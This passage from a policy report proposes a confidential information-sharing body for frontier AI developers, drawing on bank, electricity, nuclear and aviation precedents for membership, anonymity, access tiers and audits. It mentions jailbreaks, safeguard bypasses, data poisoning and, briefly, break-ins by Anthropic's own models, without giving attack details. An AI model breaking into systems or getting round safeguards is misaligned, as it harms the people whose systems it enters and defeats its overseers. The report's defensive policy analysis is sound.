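If existing members vote on applications, they can keep out competitors. In *Associated Press v. United States* (1945), the US Supreme Court upheld an order against a news agency's rules that helped members exclude rival newspapers. A developers' club would face less legal and political risk if it published its admission criteria and had staff apply them to every applicant.

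FSARC could rely on a government list to identify its most important companies. The US government's current approach to frontier models would be less helpful, because the tests for which models it covers may be classified. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported that officials did not plan to publish the framework for reviewing these models. If the list were secret, a small developer could not tell why it had failed to qualify. California's threshold of 10²⁶ training operations is public and easier to check, but it could miss a capable model that a company had made with less compute through distillation.

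Smaller developers have good reasons to want admission, since they may rent the same chips as their larger rivals and have fewer staff to find flaws. A developer with unusual suppliers can also tell the group more than another customer of the same three clouds. But each new member makes leaks more likely, and a company with poor security could expose everyone's reports. RAND has warned that overly strict government security requirements could create barriers for small firms, and a centre's entry rules could have the same effect.

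The Alliance for Critical Infrastructure limits full membership to operators with enough resources to contribute, but its leaders also plan to consult small utilities that have experienced crises. A joint AI body could offer small developers a cheaper membership. They would receive warnings about products they used and could submit reports, but would not vote on the budget. Some would receive more than they contributed, but that may be acceptable when a warning concerns a chip that a large member also uses, because the warning gives another company a reason to search for the flaw.

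Open-weight developers let others download their models, so they cannot recall the copies if someone finds a dangerous capability after release, and users can remove a model's safeguards. A collection of jailbreaks is therefore less useful to these developers once a model is public. A warning before release could still change what they publish, and information about data poisoning or a chip flaw would be as useful to them as to anyone else.

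Companies left out of the joint body could also lose business. Nolan reported that the unpublished federal framework appears to leave out open-weight models, and that some people worry customers will choose "government-approved" closed models instead. Customers could similarly prefer companies that belong to a safety body. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* calls for safety rules that do not lock the present industry structure into law. The joint body could apply that principle by forbidding members to advertise their membership as evidence that their products are safe.

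### Foreign and Chinese developers

Companies such as Canada's Cohere and South Korea's Naver would be the easiest foreign developers to admit. Their governments are American allies, and a fault in Nvidia's chips could affect these companies as much as OpenAI. Lawyers would have to check that sharing complied with each country's competition law and with American export controls, which restrict some technical information about advanced chips. These checks might delay a detailed report, so the body could approve simple warnings in advance.

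Chinese developers are the hardest case to decide, and the argument for including them is mainly about safety. Nolan described the open-weight models of Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI as uncomfortably close to the American frontier. If American developers find a way around a common safeguard and tell only each other, someone who wants help with a biological weapon may still be able to use it on one of these models.

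The argument against including Chinese companies is also strong. If American developers shared how they detect distillation, the Chinese companies they accuse of it could avoid detection. American members would probably withhold their most useful reports if they expected Chinese competitors to read them, and US agencies might refuse to take part. Chinese rules in force since September 2021 also require makers of network products to report vulnerabilities in them to the industry ministry within two days. A Chinese company that received a confidential warning about its own software might have to tell the government before it had a fix.

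Full membership therefore seems unworkable for now, but members could still warn Chinese developers about particular dangers. If a safeguard against biological misuse fails in a way that probably affects other models too, the body could send a test or a recommended repair without describing the successful attack. The maker of a widely used chip or program could tell Chinese users about a flaw, since it has to distribute the fix anyway. Public warnings, such as OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face break-in, also reach developers in China without any decision about membership.

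## Who may see the information, and how outsiders can check

Information-sharing centres usually leave the sender's name off a report. This protects the sender well in a centre with thousands of members, such as FS-ISAC, but gives little protection in a body with six members.

### Anonymity among six members

If one of six developers sends an anonymous report, a reader who knows nothing else has a one in six chance of guessing the sender. If the report mentions a chip that only two of the six use, the chance rises to one in two. The other developer that uses the chip can identify the sender, because it knows it didn't send the report itself.

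Each additional detail narrows the list. If each one rules out half the remaining companies, it takes about 13 details to identify one of 7,000 banks, but fewer than three to identify one of six developers. The name of a cloud provider and the size of a training run could easily be enough to identify a developer.

### What the remedies cost

A centre can delay a report until readers have forgotten the events that would identify the sender. Delay suits lessons from old incidents but defeats the purpose of a warning. In the invented firmware case, Alder's fingerprint led Cedar to an intruder within eight hours. If the centre had withheld the fingerprint for a month to protect Alder, the intruder would have kept its access throughout.

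Aggregation means publishing totals instead of individual reports. The Electricity Information Sharing and Analysis Center (E-ISAC) does this with break-ins, vandalism and other physical incidents. Members send it spreadsheets every week or month, and it returns trends and comparisons with other members, according to E-ISAC's *Information Sharing Guide* (2026). In a small group, members can undo the aggregation by subtraction. If a centre reports five faults in a chip that only Alder and Birch use, and Alder had two of them, Alder knows that Birch had three.

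Differential privacy, which adds random noise to the totals, makes subtraction less reliable. At a fairly strict setting, a total would typically be off by about three. That hardly matters in a total of 1,200 incidents, but it makes a total of 12 much less useful. Hiding all of one company's incidents, rather than a single incident, would take more noise.

A trusted intermediary knows the sender's name and keeps it from everyone else. Unlike delay and aggregation, this lets recipients ask the sender questions, because staff can relay the questions and answers. Each exchange might take hours, though, and the intermediary's files would be worth stealing. Staff also cannot keep the sender anonymous if the shared information itself reveals who sent it.

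Companies can also compute on encrypted or divided data, so that no one sees the inputs. Suppose Alder, Birch and Cedar want to know how many of their machines, in total, have altered firmware. Alder has 1, Birch has 0 and Cedar has 3. Each company splits its number into three random parts that add up to it, keeps one part and sends one to each of the others.

| | Part held by Alder | Part held by Birch | Part held by Cedar |
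|---|---|---|---|
| Alder's number, 1 | 40 | −25 | −14 |
| Birch's number, 0 | 12 | 7 | −19 |
| Cedar's number, 3 | −30 | 21 | 12 |
| Sum | 22 | 3 | −21 |

The companies announce only the sums, which add up to 4, the correct total. Real systems draw the parts from a much larger range. A related technique, private set intersection, would let two companies find the malicious addresses both have seen without revealing the rest of their lists.

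These methods suit questions that companies can define exactly in advance, such as which suppliers they have in common. They cannot detect whether a company entered a false zero, and they help little with a puzzling change in a model's behaviour, which engineers need to discuss. For urgent warnings, an intermediary is the best of the four remedies. Members should still assume that rivals will often guess who sent a warning, and should rely on rules about what recipients may do with the information.

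### Access tiers for dangerous information

TLP labels specify how far recipients may pass a report on. A body that handles information about dangerous capabilities also has to decide who receives which details. It could prepare up to four versions of each finding.

| Tier | Contents | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|
| Public | The problem, the affected products and the fix | Anyone |
| Member | Threat indicators, affected versions, and tests that do not reveal the attack | Security teams at member companies and at suppliers of the affected product |
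| Specialist | Jailbreaks, test conditions and failure rates | Named staff who work on that risk, including a supplier's repair engineers if they need the details |
| Restricted | Details that would substantially help someone to build a weapon or steal a model | A few named people at the sender, the body and the responsible government agency, plus anyone essential to the repair |

Suppose Alder finds that its unreleased model gives useful help with making a pathogen. The model's answers belong in the restricted tier. Specialists at Birch and Cedar could learn what kind of test revealed the ability and how often the model helped. Other members might receive only advice to repeat their biological tests before their next release. The chip maker needs none of this information. A cloud provider that sells access to Alder's models may have to switch one off, which it can do without reading the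 answers.

The sender should choose a report's first tier. The body's staff could move the report to a stricter tier immediately, because that is easy to reverse. Moving it to a wider tier should require agreement from the sender and from a specialist at another organisation. If the sender refuses while others are in danger, a duty officer could release a version without the most sensitive details, but would have to justify the decision to outside reviewers within a few days.

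A supplier's staff should get the specialist version of a report only if they can fix or contain the problem. In the earlier example of a flaw in Dogwood's network, Dogwood's repair engineers would get that version, while its model developers would get nothing extra. Dogwood would record everyone who opened the report, and an auditor could check that record.

### Electricity: a centre inside its regulator

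The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) has run E-ISAC since 1999. NERC also enforces security standards for the power grid, so it can penalise the same utilities that E-ISAC asks for frank reports. To separate these roles, NERC forbids E-ISAC's staff to pass on information about possible violations and forbids its compliance staff to ask them for it. The two groups work on separate networks, and a consultant told Utility Dive that NERC had built "a literal wall" through its Washington office.

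The centre has given useful early warnings. Ball (2025), the head of E-ISAC, told Congress in *Securing America's Energy Infrastructure* about a monitoring programme it runs with the US Department of Energy. The programme began reporting on Volt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese state, in October 2022, about seven months before the group became publicly known. Ball also described a scheme that brings in 22 equipment makers and security companies as partners. A critic quoted in an earlier Utility Dive article complained that the monitoring programme's information was neither fast nor detailed enough to act on.

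In 2023 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission 2.0, a policy group led by two members of Congress, found that despite this separation, utilities' lawyers sometimes advised them to withhold information from E-ISAC for fear of liability or enforcement. The commission saw no obvious solution, because E-ISAC would probably lose money and important relationships if it left NERC. NERC has also had to assure its own regulator that E-ISAC protects utilities' confidentiality when its information helps shape new standards, according to RTO Insider's *NERC Clarifies Information Sharing, APBs in Compliance Filing*.

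An AI body is not yet tied to a regulator by funding or relationships, so it could avoid this problem by starting outside any agency that can punish its members.

### Nuclear power: confidential reviews and an insurer

The US nuclear industry created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. INPO's teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, visit each plant and judge it against standards that often exceed the legal minimum. The plant receives a written report and an overall score. Members must keep the reports confidential and may not use INPO's information to gain a competitive advantage.

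If a plant does not improve, INPO's chief executive can approach the company's chief executive and then its board, and INPO can eventually suspend the company's membership. INPO also sends its evaluations to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a utility-owned insurer, which checks them for problems that could affect a member's insurability. A poor review can therefore have financial consequences even though the public never sees it.

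If INPO finds something that a plant must report to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), it first tells the plant's managers. If the company has broken federal rules and does not report it, INPO must make sure the NRC finds out. A 2026 NRC report describes these arrangements and puts INPO's annual budget at about $110 million, roughly ten times what ARC, the banks' systemic risk centre, spent in 2022.

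After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill, a presidential commission held INPO up as an example for the oil industry, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*. But the commission's co-chair, Bill Reilly, said any similar body would have to supplement strong federal regulation (Claims Journal, 2010). INPO has always worked alongside a regulator with its own inspectors, so it is hard to say how much of the nuclear industry's improvement is due to INPO.

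*NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), by Congress's auditors at GAO, found no evidence that the regulator was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. In 1982, however, the regulator had cut one kind of special inspection from ten a year to between three and six because INPO was doing similar work. The regulator's inspectors had to read INPO's evaluations of the plants they inspected but could not take or copy them.

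The auditors also found that INPO's private warnings had replaced some public ones. In about 12 cases over two years, the regulator decided not to issue a public notice about a safety problem because INPO had already told the industry. One case concerned faulty settings on relief valves at three plants. The regulator issued about 90 notices a year, so the public missed roughly one in sixteen of the notices it would otherwise have received.

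AI developers could copy INPO's peer reviews, but Birch would hesitate to let Alder's engineers inspect its training systems. Nuclear companies have much less to hide from one another because few of them compete for the same customers. Frontier developers also do not appear to have a mutual insurer, as nuclear utilities do, and the largest could probably afford to go without insurance. Requiring a satisfactory review for cloud contracts or government purchases might put similar pressure on developers.

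### Aviation: protection for people who report

The proposed SAFE exchange is modeled on the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pays for that system, but NASA runs it and collects the reports to keep them away from the regulator. A pilot who makes a mistake sends NASA an account, with contact details on a separate strip. NASA's analysts can phone the pilot with questions before they return the strip as proof of filing and keep only the anonymous account.

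If the FAA later learns of the violation another way, it will normally waive the fine or licence suspension, provided the pilot reported within ten days, broke the rule unintentionally and has had no violation in the previous five years. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. It gives pilots a personal reason to report, and NASA has received well over a million reports since 1976. An engineer at an AI developer could benefit from similar protection, although a report of an unusual training failure would be harder to anonymise than a report of a missed radio call.

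Collecting safety data does not guarantee that anyone will act on it. On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Flying reported more than 15,000 near misses between helicopters and commercial aeroplanes at the airport from October 2021 to December 2024, or about 13 a day. Yet Broderick reports in *FAA Data Did Not Flag Midair Collision Risks Before DCA Accident* that one of the FAA's main risk assessment tools had identified no near-collisions in Washington's airspace among more than 800 incidents over three years. The two counts must have used different data or definitions.

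The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, concluded that the FAA had not analysed the available data sufficiently or corrected the danger in time (NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*). The NTSB's final report (2026) also criticised the FAA and the Army for failing to share data proactively. An AI body could reduce the risk of similar failures by making one named person responsible for each recurring near miss, with a deadline to recommend a fix or explain why none is needed.

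### What outsiders could inspect

People outside an AI information-sharing body could not read most of its reports, but they could still learn whether it works. The simplest evidence is a published count. RH-ISAC, the centre for retailers and hotels, reported that 59% of its members actively shared information in 2025 and that the community shared nearly 20,000 items. These figures show that many members contribute, but not whether the items were useful.

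Counts also depend on what members have to report. E-ISAC receives some mandatory reports as well as voluntary ones, and NERC publishes an anonymised summary each year. NERC's *2024 Annual Report on Cyber Security Incidents* (2025) describes three incidents, all unsuccessful attempts, and counts 16 over four years. RTO Insider's *NERC* (2026) reports only one in 2025. Attacks may have become rarer, or utilities may not be counting every attempt. NERC is rewriting the rule to set a minimum standard for what utilities report.

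Exercises can test the channel without revealing a real weakness. E-ISAC's GridEx exercise in November 2025 involved more than 370 organisations, 48% more than in 2023, according to the American Public Power Association (2025). NERC published the lessons the following March. An AI body could go further with a surprise test, in which an auditor gives one developer a harmless file with a distinctive fingerprint and measures how long the others take to search for it. Researchers have already traced sharing among security vendors in much the same way.

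An independent auditor could also compare a company's internal records with what it shared. If a developer withholds one of the 20 findings it should share in a year, an auditor who checks five at random has a 25% chance of catching the omission. In the six-firm game, with a discount factor of 0.9, that would be enough to sustain sharing when each disclosure costs 3, but not quite when it costs 3.5. Checking ten would raise the chance to 50%. The auditor would still miss a finding nobody wrote down, so the audit should include interviews with engineers.

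Finally, a small review board with no ties to the members could read any report, including restricted ones. Like nuclear inspectors, the board could read documents without taking copies. It would publish a yearly judgement on whether the staff had warned the right companies and whether any member had misused a rival's information. Because the members would pay for the auditor, the board should choose the auditor and replace it every few years.

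### Five measures

The body should publish the following figures each year for the group as a whole. "Affected organisations" means members and suppliers that use the faulty product or face the same attack, whether or not they have suffered harm.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Time to the last warning | Hours from when a company first records a suspected problem until the last affected member receives a warning it can act on |
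| Coverage | The share of affected organisations that received a warning within 72 hours of that first record |
| Response | The share of warned organisations that confirmed within 14 days that they had searched for the problem and dealt with anything they found |
| Withheld findings | The share of findings in the auditor's sample that a company should have shared but did not |
| Corrections | The share of warnings that the body later withdrew or substantially changed |

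In the firmware case, the time to the last warning is two hours with the joint channel and 30 days without it. The body should publish both the median and the slowest time. If five warnings took 2, 3, 5, 8 and 720 hours, the median of five hours would hide the month that one company spent unprotected.

The measures are also a check on one another, since a body that sent every suspicion to everyone would have excellent times but many corrections. Companies could improve their times by searching less carefully, because the time is counted only from when they find something. By the time Anthropic found its fourth break-in, even an immediate warning would have been too late to prevent much. The auditor should therefore also record when each problem began.

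An AI body with six members might base a year's results on only a handful of cases. NERC declined to draw conclusions about trends in attack methods from 16 reports. The AI body should publish the number of cases beside each percentage and leave out breakdowns by chip or cloud that would identify a company.

### Secrecy and candour

Private sharing can let an industry deal with a problem without telling the people at risk, and the missing nuclear notices are the clearest example. In 1990, members of Congress complained that the regulator had not reviewed certain INPO safety reports on the Seabrook plant before granting it a full-power licence. The regulator then told its inspectors to read every evaluation.

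INPO's officials told GAO that publishing INPO's reports would make plant staff less open and companies more defensive, and that companies would then aim to meet the rules instead of exceeding them. In 1990 a federal court accepted that the regulator would work less effectively if it could not keep some of INPO's reports confidential, as it had promised. INPO's argument is plausible, but INPO was defending its own secrecy, and GAO did not test the claim. The electricity lawyers' advice shows that people are not always candid even when they are promised confidentiality.

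AI developers have sometimes been candid in public, as Anthropic was about break-ins by its models. But an engineer describing a near miss that nobody else has noticed needs confidentiality more.

Nuclear companies must report certain events to the regulator, which makes those reports public, while INPO's frank analysis of the same events stays private. An AI body could similarly publish what happened, who was at risk and what has changed, without releasing engineers' accounts of their own mistakes or instructions for repeating an attack.

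A private warning should never replace a public notice that would help people protect themselves. Otherwise, the body could set a default of publishing the basic facts 90 days after a fix. A member that wanted a longer delay would have to give the review board a written reason, and the board would reconsider the delay every year.
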